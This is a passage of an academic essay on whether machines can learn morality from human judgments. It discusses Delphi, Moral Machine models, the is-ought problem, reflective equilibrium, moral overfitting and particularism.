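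They also derived a weight for each character from the network's choices between pairs. Adding up weights from this short list gave the same verdict as the network in 92.1% of real dilemmas, whereas always guessing the more common verdict would have matched it in 77.7%.

The researchers found it much harder to locate where the network computes this score than to recover the pattern from its verdicts. They identified 45 of the 256 units in part of one layer that seemed to carry the score, but switching those units off lowered agreement with the weights only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

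### Cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people with various reasons for going to the front of a line at a deli, at airport security or for a bathroom. The 25 reasons included a customer needing to replace a dropped soup spoon and a diabetic urgently needing sugar.

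If people followed "don't cut in line" without exceptions, nearly everyone would have said no to every case, and they did not. A better rule might be that you may skip the line unless you want the main thing people are waiting for. This explains why a customer can ask for a new spoon but not for a sandwich. But it also implies that the diabetic has to wait, and that a customer with several questions about next week's catering order does not. Participants' answers did not divide this way, and the proportion who said yes varied by degrees from case to case.

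Awad and colleagues regard this as a first hint that people were not using a simple rule, but I think the evidence is weak. Each person could answer only yes or no, so if six people in ten accept a case, we can't tell from the totals whether everyone is weighing it up or people are applying different simple rules quite strictly.

Participants also estimated how cutting in would affect the person who did it, the people at different points in the line, and everyone in the line combined. Another question was how much better or worse things would be if everyone in the same situation cut in. The answers to this question correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The worse people expected things to be, the less likely they were to find cutting in acceptable. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking *universalization* and connect it with contractualism, the family of theories in which morality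 depends on what people could agree to. Universalization also resembles Kant's test for maxims.

The correlation does not prove that people reached their verdicts by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, because they may have disapproved first and expected bad results afterwards. Half the participants answered the questions about effects before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people consider the effects whether or not anyone asks them to, but the result would be the same if the effects had no influence on their verdicts.

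The proposed model is a diagram that links the facts of a case to a person's evaluations of them, and those evaluations to a verdict. It extends an existing way of representing preferences that hold other things being equal, such as a preference for red wine over white with meat. Anyone can read the diagram, but it is closer to a list of questions than to a rule. Someone who learned from it to ask "what if everyone did that?" would still have to work out the answer in the case of a dropped spoon. But she could ask the same question at a petrol station, where a rule about delis would not help her.

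### Delphi

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, covers a much wider range of situations. Its developers collected 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly from American crowdworkers, and trained a language model to predict them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported that Delphi correctly predicted 92.8% of judgments outside its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time.

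Delphi opened to the public online in October 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries. Visitors soon obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal four years later, reports the same 92.8%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its instructions included some examples, so part of its original disadvantage was probably that the instructions hadn't shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Both GPT models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

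Delphi's verdicts can change with a single added detail, as people's do in the example of the broken promise. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives another example, in which Delphi classifies ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, still bad on a workday, but justifiable during a meeting.

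Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training examples, fewer than two thousand judgments, and about 93% with all of them. This lends some support to the claim that people could learn moral words from a limited number of cases. But the comparison with a child is imperfect, because Delphi started from a language model that had already learned from a great deal of text, presumably including many moral opinions.

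The kind of example used in training also affected accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared training on only simple acts, such as speaking, with training on a mixture that included acts in context, such as speaking loudly in a library. The mixture gave 89.7% accuracy and the simple acts 87.1%, although the mixed set was only a seventh of the size. A model seems to learn more from examples in which context changes the verdict than from a larger number of examples in which it does not.

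The test cases came from the same collections as the training cases, so 92.8% measures how well Delphi judges cases similar to those it was trained on. Its verdicts were less reliable elsewhere. The developers admit that it had trouble with acts that may be illegal, and that being in a hurry, for example, should never make it acceptable to run a red light. The Carnegie Council article reports that when somebody asked about Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi answered that spending $15 is reasonable, $15,000 or even $15 million is okay, and $15 billion is wasteful, although most people would set the limit much lower.

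### Which moral theory Delphi's answers resemble

Delphi's developers did not give it any general moral principles, and nobody can find one by inspecting its eleven billion parameters. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) reasoned that if Delphi can handle new situations, it must have learned some general principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith made a similar argument from learning, but inferred only that there is a pattern, which need not be a principle anyone could recognise.

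Agreement with people on ordinary cases doesn't show which principles a system has learned, because different moral theories often give the same answers in those cases. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian would agree, but so could someone who thinks both acts are wrong and the second is worse. Fraser and colleagues therefore adapted questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlooks.

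On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, meaning personal rights and freedoms, followed by divinity, which includes purity, and then community. On another, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. Earlier research had found that Americans, especially younger ones, rely mainly on autonomy, and that people who call themselves liberal or progressive tend to value care and fairness more. Fraser and colleagues had expected Delphi's answers to resemble the views of the people who supplied its training data, and they mostly did.

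The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Delphi's answers agreed with every item on impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's well-being matters equally, but with none of the items on instrumental harm, the view that harming people can be justified for the greater good. One of the impartial beneficence items is that you must sacrifice your own leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency. Delphi's answers therefore fit neither utilitarianism, which would accept instrumental harm, nor everyday morality, which seldom requires such a sacrifice.

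These results show which general statements Delphi accepts, but its verdicts on particular cases might follow a different pattern. People's verdicts can also fail to match the general statements they accept, as seems to have happened with Churchland's congressman.

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, trained a program to identify the moral theory that best fits a case. It represents each case with three numbers, for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which add up to one. They point out that one act can have several justifications, as when somebody withholds information to prevent harm, to follow an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person. The program classified cases with 88.89% accuracy, using a set of 450 cases, 30 for each of fifteen more specific theories. But a language model had written some of the cases to illustrate a particular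 theory, and the program also received information such as which principles an act upheld. The result therefore shows that a program can recognise textbook examples of moral theories, but it is not evidence that people's own verdicts follow those theories.

### Changes that should make no difference

A good judge of moral cases changes her verdict when a relevant fact changes and keeps it when only the wording or the order changes. The systems described here often respond quite well to changes in relevant facts, but they are less reliable at keeping the same verdict when only the wording or order is different.

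Fraser and colleagues found that a small change in phrasing could alter the views Delphi's answers seemed to express. In one part of a questionnaire, Delphi accepted every statement and rejected nearly every direct negation, which seems consistent. But it also nearly always accepted statements such as "Sometimes I am proud of my country", which most people would take to mean "sometimes but not always". Delphi apparently treated this as a weaker version of "I am proud of my country", so the researchers had to word the milder disagreements as negative statements.

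Models that agree with people may not give stable answers either. Goel and colleagues cite an evaluation of 52 language models on Moral Machine dilemmas, which found that larger models agreed more closely with people's overall preferences. A model could do well on that test and still change its answer when two groups swap places, since the test would measure only how often it sided with the majority.

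The small transformer had this fault. For example, it might give a 70% probability to saving a doctor rather than an athlete when the doctor's group is listed second, but only 60% when it is listed first. Goel and colleagues corrected this by running each dilemma in both orders and averaging the results, which in this example gives 65% either way. The readable models of Agrawal and colleagues needed no such correction for the characters' values, because the researchers had required each character to have the same value on both sides. In both studies, the researchers had to supply the principle that the order of the groups does not matter, and the transformer had not fully learned it from millions of choices.

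## Whether a regularity in judgments can show what ought to be done

A verdict on a dilemma should not depend on which group of pedestrians is described first. This claim about how people ought to judge would still be correct if millions of visitors to the Moral Machine had favoured whichever group came first. Philosophers disagree about how much support a regularity in moral judgments needs from independent principles like this one to show what ought to be done. Some think that without such a principle, a regularity shows only what people approve of. Others think it can also be evidence of what is right, and that moral philosophers have never had much other evidence.

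### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the move. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) uses Daniel Singer's more exact version of the point: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion."

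An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. A claim is normative if it is about what people ought to do, or about what is right, wrong, good or bad. "Lying is unethical" is normative, but "many people find deception unethical" is not. People could disapprove of deception even if there were nothing wrong with lying, so we cannot validly infer that lying is unethical from their disapproval. A logical trick can put an "ought" in the conclusion. If many people find deception unethical, it follows that either many people find deception unethical or everyone ought to wear a hat. But this conclusion is not relevantly normative, because it gives nobody a duty to wear a hat.

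Kim and colleagues apply this point to attempts to give machines moral values by training them on what people do or say. One example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft designed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and when it began to reply in kind, Microsoft immediately ended the experiment. Tay had successfully learned from its data. A rule derived from what people approve of can accurately describe their approval whether they approve of kindness or of racism.

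We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that this would work, but they ask what could justify the premise, since it is itself a claim about what ought to be. The premise is also hard to believe, because people favour their own group and often fail to notice wrongdoing when they benefit from not noticing it. Asking better judges doesn't help much, because studies have found that irrelevant factors affect professional ethicists' verdicts too. We need a standard for deciding whose verdicts to use, and deriving that standard from the verdicts would be circular.

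They propose to start from principles that we can defend independently, and to use observations of people only to apply them. One such principle is that your reasons for acting must be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts as you do. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it gets him there sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists would probably start to ignore sirens, and his siren would no longer get him there sooner, so his plan fails the test. We could survey motorists to learn whether they would ignore the sirens, but we would still need the principle to explain why that matters.

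Opinion can also affect what is right in a more direct way. In some countries, drivers pull out of side streets without waiting for a gap, and the traffic makes room because everybody expects it. Elsewhere, doing the same is likely to cause a crash. What people consider acceptable therefore helps determine how one ought to drive, but only because it affects who gets hurt.

Kim and colleagues base their test on what they call the universality of reason. If I think certain reasons justify my action, I must accept that they would justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply. This is plausible, but the test may not be independent of judgments about cases. Suppose a man plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty then. If everyone with that reason turned up, the courts would be full, so his plan seems to fail the test. Yet hardly anybody thinks he is doing something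 wrong. Defenders of such tests usually reply that the test needs refining or that we have misdescribed his plan, which means they are treating the judgment about his case as evidence.

### No agreed answers to check against

A related complaint is that moral judgments can't be checked against agreed correct answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this makes it impossible to construct a benchmark for ethics, meaning a standard set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks for recognising photographs also contain errors, with an average of 3.3% of labels wrong in some of the most widely used collections, but anyone who doubts that a photograph shows a cat can look at it again. Someone who doubts the majority's verdict on a Moral Machine dilemma has nothing comparable to check. A program that scores well on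 these dilemmas agrees with the website's visitors, which is only a proxy for being right.

LaCroix and Luccioni also object that an ethics benchmark presupposes *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Emotivists say that moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists say that they are all false. If either group is right, there are no moral facts for a benchmark to measure. LaCroix and Luccioni claim only that researchers cannot take realism for granted, not that it is false. They consider the reply that a program could learn to recognise pictures of unicorns although there are no unicorns. They answer that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn.

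They add that even if there are moral facts, no set of test cases could cover the world's endless unusual situations. This limits what a good score can show, but we can still learn something from testing, just as we do from a driving test that covers very few of the situations a driver will face.

The objection about realism applies equally to moral philosophers who test their theories against cases. Many philosophers who reject realism still argue about right and wrong, and think that some moral views are better than others. The practical difficulty is more serious. We can check a moral verdict only by relying on other moral verdicts, and people disagree most about the cases where a check would be most useful.

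LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because this forces them to say which values they mean and whose. The advice would prevent some misleading advertising. But a company that trains a machine to match its customers' values has not shown that those values are good, and it has taken a moral view by choosing them. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, similarly argue that methods that reward a machine for appropriate behaviour always rely, at least implicitly, on some moral theory to decide what counts as appropriate.

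### Judgments as evidence

Moral philosophers also start from judgments about cases. Ross called the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them with the sense perceptions on which natural science relies. Hooker and Kim quote this remark to criticise it. But Ross added that, just as we reject some perceptions as illusory, we have to reject some convictions when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection.

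John Rawls later called a method of this kind *reflective equilibrium*. We start with the judgments we are most confident in, such as those we make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. We then look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we give up whichever we have less reason to keep, and we continue until our principles and judgments agree.

When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, either may have to be revised. The principle that one should always save as many lives as possible implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy person for his organs if that would save five patients. Most people keep the judgment that this would be wrong and change the principle. But suppose a landlord sees nothing wrong in refusing to let rooms to Irish people, and also believes that the only fair reasons to turn a tenant away are that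 she won't pay the rent or will damage the room. If he thinks about it honestly, he will keep the principle and give up the judgment.

This method does not violate Hume's rule, because it starts from moral premises. You use the judgment that it would be wrong to kill the patient, not the fact that you think so. A researcher who knows only that nine people in ten said it would be wrong needs a further premise, that these people are usually right about such things. Kim and colleagues can fairly point out that this premise is partly about morality and is not in her data. But it assumes much less than the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those are.

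The researcher's inference also need not be deductively valid. A thermometer can be wrong, so we can't deduce a room's temperature from the reading, but it is sensible to rely on the reading if we have some reason to think the thermometer works. Hume's rule implies that facts about people's verdicts can't by themselves prove a moral conclusion. Whether the verdicts support the conclusion depends on how reliable the people are.

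Evidence of a fact is usually different from what makes it a fact. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Similarly, suppose a woman promised to collect an elderly neighbour from the station and left him standing in the rain. If she then persuaded the whole town that there was nothing wrong with this, their opinion of her would change, but she would still have broken her promise and left him in the rain. The town could never be mistaken if its approval made acts right, but if its approval is only evidence, it may be mistaken, and we can ask how often.

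There are some reasons to think that a regularity in judgments can show what ought to be done. Railton (2017) presents evidence that people learn to evaluate situations from a standpoint other than their own, and considers whether moral intuitions come from such learning. If he is right, an intuition may contain information that the person cannot put into words. Another reason is that a majority can be much more reliable than its members, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

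If 101 people judge independently and each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. In practice, people's mistakes are seldom independent, because people who grew up in the same place tend to make the same ones. If a town's inhabitants have all learned to look down on foreigners, another ten thousand answers from that town will add very little. A large collection of judgments therefore protects well against mistakes that vary from person to person, but almost not at all against mistakes that people share.

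Critics of reflective equilibrium similarly worry that it may only make people's prejudices more consistent. This can happen, since a fanatic could reach a perfect fit between terrible principles and terrible judgments. But independently defended principles do not avoid the problem entirely, because people also test them by what they imply about cases such as the tennis player's.

### Correcting the judgments

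One response is to correct people's judgments before learning from them. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. telling him that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. Still half asleep, he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to build a program that predicts what he would have decided if he had been informed, clear-headed and impartial.

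The idea resembles Firth's ideal observer theory, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such an observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong. They do not assume that the disapproval makes it wrong, and they allow that ideal observers could be mistaken.

They begin by asking members of the public which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney, and plan to ask doctors and hospital administrators too. They edit the answers into a list and check it with new participants. They then ask people to choose between patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient and one who has waited longer. Participants may flip a coin instead, which shows what differences they consider too small to matter. A program learns to predict each person's choices from the features on the list.

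In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should make no difference. Nearly everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. They disagreed more about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants.

To correct for ignorance, the researchers could give some participants more information than others and measure how their choices changed. To correct for confusion, they could compare choices between patients who differ in three features with choices between patients who differ in nine. To reduce bias, they could hide features such as race. They would also have to check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike receive kidneys equally often, because information such as a postcode can indirectly reveal race.

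The proposal builds on a claim by Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court. He argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported his claim.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that correcting moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias imposes no outside standards, because people already agree that these distort moral judgment. This is true in general, but it is much less clear in particular cases. Suppose a participant prefers Alan to Brian, then learns that Alan once went to prison for robbery, and now prefers Brian. We could say that ignorance distorted her original choice, or that prejudice against former prisoners distorts her new one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would prefer the informed choice if the information is relevant and she sees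 it as relevant. But their participants disagreed about whether a criminal record is relevant.

It can be just as hard to identify confusion. If somebody gives less weight to a patient's children when she is shown nine features than when she is shown three, she may be confused. Or she may be right, as holists would expect, if one of the other six features is that the patient abused the children. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion can be difficult to tell apart from a justified change in weight.

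*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments on the effects of order, disgust and other influences, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is already part of a moral theory, though some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. The order in which two patients appear on a screen is surely one of them, so correcting for it relies on a norm that almost nobody would dispute. Nationality is a harder case. If most people in a town think foreigners should wait longest for a kidney, the surveys would count nationality as a relevant feature, and a correction based on what the participants call bias would not remove it. The researchers could remove it on other grounds, but they would need a principle that the surveys did not supply, as Kim and colleagues would expect.

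The program could still help the surgeon. It only needs to be more reliable than he is when half asleep. If it disagreed with him, he would have a reason to think again or ring a colleague.

### Fitting the errors

Some errors will survive any correction, and a learner can fit them along with everything else. Suppose your friend is often late. Suppose also that on a scale from 0 to 10, each hour she keeps you waiting makes her lateness exactly one point more wrong. You rate five occasions, but mood and tiredness make some of your ratings slightly inaccurate. We can fit a straight line to these ratings, or a curve with terms up to *x*⁴:

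| Hours late | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (new case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wrongness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Your rating | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | |
| Straight line | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Curve | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | −6.5 |

The straight line with the smallest total squared error is *y* = *x* + 0.1. It misses all five ratings, while the curve fits them perfectly. But when your friend is six hours late, the line is almost exactly right and the curve gives a rating outside the scale.

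This is overfitting. The line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, but the curve has five, one for each rating, so it would have fitted any five ratings, even random ones. Its perfect fit is therefore no evidence of a real pattern. Statisticians often guard against overfitting by holding back some of the data. If we hide your fifth rating, which was 5, and fit the other four, the best line predicts 5.25 for it, while a curve that fits the four exactly, with terms up to *x*³, predicts 12.

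Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers run the same risk. On this view, they often build *moral models*, which use the non-moral facts of a case to predict a moral verdict. Unlike a moral law, a model does not make the verdict true, and it can be useful even if it is simplified or partly false. For example, utilitarians who think the right act is the one that actually produces the most happiness can still use "do whatever you expect to produce the most happiness" as a model, because it will usually identify the right act. The data for a model are cases paired with the verdicts philosophers want it to give.

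Powers's main example comes from Kant. One version of his categorical imperative requires us to treat humanity, in any person, always as an end and never merely as a means. It does not distinguish between men and women. Yet Kant defended the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers describes this as a model with an extra parameter, added to fit what people around Kant took for granted, but does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

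Powers sees several things wrong with such a model. The addition is ad hoc, and similar additions could make the principle fit any custom. The model also predicts badly, because if husbands are superior to wives, unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life are likely to seem acceptable too. Finally, it conceals bad data. The original principle conflicted with the marriage laws of the time, which could have warned Kant that something was wrong with those laws. It was possible to see this in Königsberg, where in 1792 the mayor, Kant's friend Theodor von Hippel, published a book arguing for women's civil equality.

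Powers thinks that moral philosophers still work in a similar way. One philosopher proposes a principle, another describes a case where it gives the wrong answer, and someone adds a clause to deal with the case. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many of them with further variations.

The usual remedies are less effective in ethics. Philosophers may not have enough reliable verdicts to hold some back, and it is not clear which ones they should hold back. Doing so also fails to detect errors that run through all the data. If Kant had held back his neighbours' opinions about women in public life, the model with the extra parameter would probably have predicted them very well. The exception for wives was a stable part of their beliefs, not a random fluctuation like your rating after a bad night. Overfitting may therefore be the wrong name for this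 model's main fault, though Powers does say that overfitting is only one sign of its problems.

Powers recommends that philosophers be more selective about which cases lead them to revise a model, giving more weight to those that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. In the original trolley case, a bystander can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both cases fit the rule "harm one to save many". In one of Kamm's cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and it will stop only if the diverted trolley hits the one person. Powers suggests that a model of harming one to save many may not need to cover this case, although a true moral law would.

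It is hard to apply this advice without already knowing which details matter. The bridge case also differs from the original because it uses the man's body to stop the trolley, and many philosophers think this difference is decisive. Powers accepts that some strange cases may be very important for other reasons.

### Whether doubtful intuitions favour simple principles

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier argued that the less we trust our moral intuitions, the simpler and less dependent on context our principles should be. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), he criticised philosophers who rely on intuitions specific to health and medicine. He compared moral theory with fitting a curve, where the more error we expect in our data, the simpler the curve we should draw. He added that this might lead us to a very simple principle such as utilitarianism, but need not.

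Your ratings of your friend show why this makes sense. You gave two hours and three hours the same score. If you knew your ratings were always accurate, the straight line would be wrong, and you would have to explain why the scores were the same. But if a rating can easily be off by half a point, there is probably nothing to explain.

In the blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson argues that we should expect a lot of error in moral intuitions because they depend on how someone describes a situation and vary widely between individuals and cultures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly suggests that some deeply held moral beliefs may come from mental shortcuts that sometimes produce mistakes.

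However, Hanson's argument works best for errors that go in different directions. If you disliked your friend and added two points to every rating, the best line would be *y* = *x* + 2.1, which is just as straight as before but about two points too high everywhere. Mental shortcuts and upbringing are likely to cause errors of this kind. For example, "Wives should obey their husbands" is a simple principle, and many societies have had thousands of judgments to support it.

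A more fundamental reply is that morality may be complex. Ross thought it mattered more for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple. If an hour's lateness does not matter at all, but a longer delay ruins the whole evening, a straight line will be wrong however carefully we draw it. Doubt about our intuitions is a reason to distrust the fine details of a complicated principle, but not a reason to think that morality has no fine details. The amount of data also matters, as it did for the models of the Moral Machine choices, because a complicated principle is easier to support with many judgments than with few.

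Hanson's comparison partly allows for this, since he notes that only some regions of the data may be suspect. People's judgments may be reliable about everyday promises to friends but unreliable about policies that affect millions of strangers. If so, people could reasonably accept a detailed principle about promises and a much simpler one about policy.

It also matters why a principle is complicated. "Pleasure is good, unless it is malicious" and "treat all persons as equals, except wives" each add one exception to a simple principle. But we can explain what is wrong with enjoying another person's pain, and the explanation also applies to cases nobody had in mind when adding the exception. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for treating wives as less than equal. An exception is some evidence that morality is complex at that point if it has a good explanation, but not if it only makes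 the principle fit an awkward verdict.

### How a pattern could show that a judgment is mistaken

A pattern that fits every judgment cannot show that any of them is wrong, so the curve, which fit all your ratings, could not have been used to correct one. The line gives 3.1 for the day your friend was three hours late, while you gave 2.5, which is a reason to reconsider that rating. But the line could also be wrong at that point. To conclude that the rating is wrong, we need some reason to trust the line more, such as a large number of other ratings that support it. It also helps to have an explanation of the rating that has nothing to do with how wrong the lateness was, such as that you had just had good news.

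Agrawal and colleagues used a pattern in moral judgments to dismiss a Moral Machine result that favoured animals over people, because it did not fit the results of similar dilemmas. They had good evidence that this result did not represent what people usually think. They did not need to know whether people are right to value human lives above those of animals, and their method could not have told them, because a mistake that nearly everyone makes would not produce an odd result.

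A pattern in moral judgments can expose a shared mistake only if it includes judgments that the mistake has not affected. The opinions of Kant's neighbours about marriage may have been consistent with each other. They conflicted with what many of them believed about how one person may treat another, but only if a person's sex is irrelevant to how others may treat her. Hippel could argue that it is irrelevant, for instance by pointing out that the reasons people gave for men's rights were equally good reasons for women's. A program trained on both sets of opinions might have learned "respect every person, except wives" and predicted the next opinion correctly. It might even have revealed how much a person's sex affected people's judgments, but somebody would still have had to ask whether it should affect them at all.

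## Whether a pattern that nobody can state can guide and justify

Suppose somebody has learned a pattern that contains no mistakes. If she knows enough about an act, she can tell whether it is wrong, even if it is unlike any act she has encountered. But nobody, including her, can put the pattern into words. Particularists tend to think she has everything a moral judge needs. Many generalists think she lacks something, because other people have to decide whether to rely on her, and anyone who loses out by her decisions may want to know why.

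She can use the pattern to guide her own choices. If she is at a wedding and has to decide whether to leave and drive a dying man to hospital, she sees that leaving would not be wrong, and goes. A principle in words would not always help her more, because even a correct standard can take too long to apply. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Stenseke gives the example of someone at a salad bar who wants the best-tasting salad. The aim is easy to state, but ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes do, so the sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, or about 1.07 billion, which would take about 34 years to consider at one a second. Someone choosing among 30 charitable projects that help or hinder each other would have the same trouble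 applying "do the most good".

### Whether to trust Patty

Other people cannot see the pattern she follows. Brad Hooker (not the Hooker who wrote with Kim) argues in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* (2000) that people who reject principles would be hard to rely on. He assumes that one purpose of a shared morality is to assure people that others won't attack, rob or lie to them, or break promises to them. The law provides some of this assurance, but few people want courts to enforce spoken promises between spouses.

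Hooker imagines a farmer, Patty, who will go bankrupt unless you help her get her crop in now. In return she promises to help with yours next month, and without her help you will go bankrupt too. You have never met her and have no time to ask anyone about her. Neither the law nor fear for her reputation would make her keep her promise. You know only that she is a particularist determined to act morally. As a holist about reasons, she thinks any fact could deprive a promise of its weight, so she might sincerely conclude next month that her promise gives her no reason to help you. If you refuse the deal because of this, you will both lose your farms.

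Hooker compares her with Gerry, who follows Ross. Gerry thinks that breaking a promise always counts against an act, apart from the usual exceptions for force, fraud and immoral promises. He would not abandon your harvest to spend the week working for Oxfam, but he would if he had to save a relative's life. A one-in-two risk to his mother would obviously be enough and a one-in-a-million risk obviously wouldn't, but you would have to guess about the risks in between.

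Particularists can object that you are then relying on Gerry's judgement, just as you would on Patty's. Hooker replies that Gerry is at least sure to give the promise some weight, and that only a few kinds of fact could outweigh it.

Hooker claims that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that enables strangers to trust each other. He does not claim that Patty would make more moral mistakes than Gerry, and he points out that the most reliable partner would be someone who mistakenly thought it always wrong to break a promise. Some philosophers would object that a view can be true even if it would be bad for people to believe it. Hooker accepts this for bizarre cases, such as a demon who makes people suffer for believing the truth. But he thinks it counts against a moral view if its wide acceptance would do a lot of harm in the ordinary world. He admits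 that particularists may reject his premise about the purpose of morality.

Particularists can also reply that Patty is an unusual stranger, since you know her philosophical opinions and nothing about her judgement. Hooker says some of his best friends consider themselves particularists, and he would trust their promises. He suspects they behave like followers of Ross, whatever they think they believe. But they may just be good judges of cases, and good judges keep most of their promises.

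Jonathan Dancy, in his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a conviction about a particular case can be as firm as any principle. According to the encyclopedia's longer entry, he has also suggested that some features have a default status, so they count in a certain way unless something explains why they don't. If Patty thought this about promises, she could not disregard a promise without an explanation.

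This makes Patty more predictable, and it suggests that Hooker's argument depends on what strangers know about each other. Two people who grew up in the same farming village may have learned the same pattern about harvest promises, and could then predict each other confidently even though neither could state it. You come from elsewhere, so Patty can quickly tell you what to expect by stating a principle. Even if you knew that her judgement was perfect, and so that she would do the right thing next month, you could work out what she would do only if you could judge for yourself what was right.

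Patty might also deceive herself. If someone offers her a cheap holiday in the week of your harvest, she can always find some difference between her situation and a plain case of duty, and may persuade herself that it matters. Dancy replies that the remedy for poor judgement is better judgement. He thinks Patty should look again, as hard as she can, and ask whether she is really so different from other people. He admits that this can fail, but says that an appeal to principle can fail too. However, when Patty looks again, she uses the same judgement that the offer has already distorted. If she had accepted a principle before the offer came, both of you could compare her new conclusion with it. Someone with a perfect grasp of the pattern would not need this check, but people are not good at knowing whether their own grasp is perfect.

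### Rules and expert judgement

Even if rules help people to trust each other, they might lead to worse decisions. Dancy thinks that if a feature mattered in one case, we shouldn't conclude that it must matter in the next, only that it may well matter and that we should look and see. David McNaughton wrote that moral principles are "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". For example, a nurse who always answers patients' questions truthfully might tell a terrified man on his way into surgery exactly how many people die of the operation, when he only wanted reassurance.

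Jennifer Zamzow (2015), in *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, answers particularists with research on other kinds of decisions. The research suggests that people can learn to use rules with discernment, and that rule-based models tend to outperform even expert judgement. Zamzow thinks this leaves particularists with two unattractive options. If they advise against using rules in any practical decision, their advice will make many decisions worse. If they object only to moral rules, they have to explain why moral decisions are different.

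Particularists could reasonably choose the second option. To show that a rule does better than an expert, researchers need an independent way to tell which decisions were good, and moral verdicts are much harder to check than forecasts. Zamzow's evidence is most relevant when a moral decision depends on a forecast, such as which of two patients would live longer with a new kidney. A rule might predict this better than the surgeon. But accurate predictions would not show that the kidney should go to the patient who would live longer.

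The research also compares rules with real experts, who make mistakes. No rule could do better than a pattern that is correct in every case. So the evidence gives us reason to doubt that experts have learned such a pattern, but no reason to ignore the pattern if somebody has learned it.

### A standard short enough to cite

Suppose you made the deal and Patty never came. Your crop has rotted, and you ask her why she didn't come. She answers that she considered everything, that staying away was not wrong, and that her moral judgement has never failed. If you knew this record was genuine, you would have good reason to believe she did nothing wrong, much as a patient can have good reason to trust a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis. But you still would not know what mattered more than your farm, and you could not check her facts or point out something she had overlooked.

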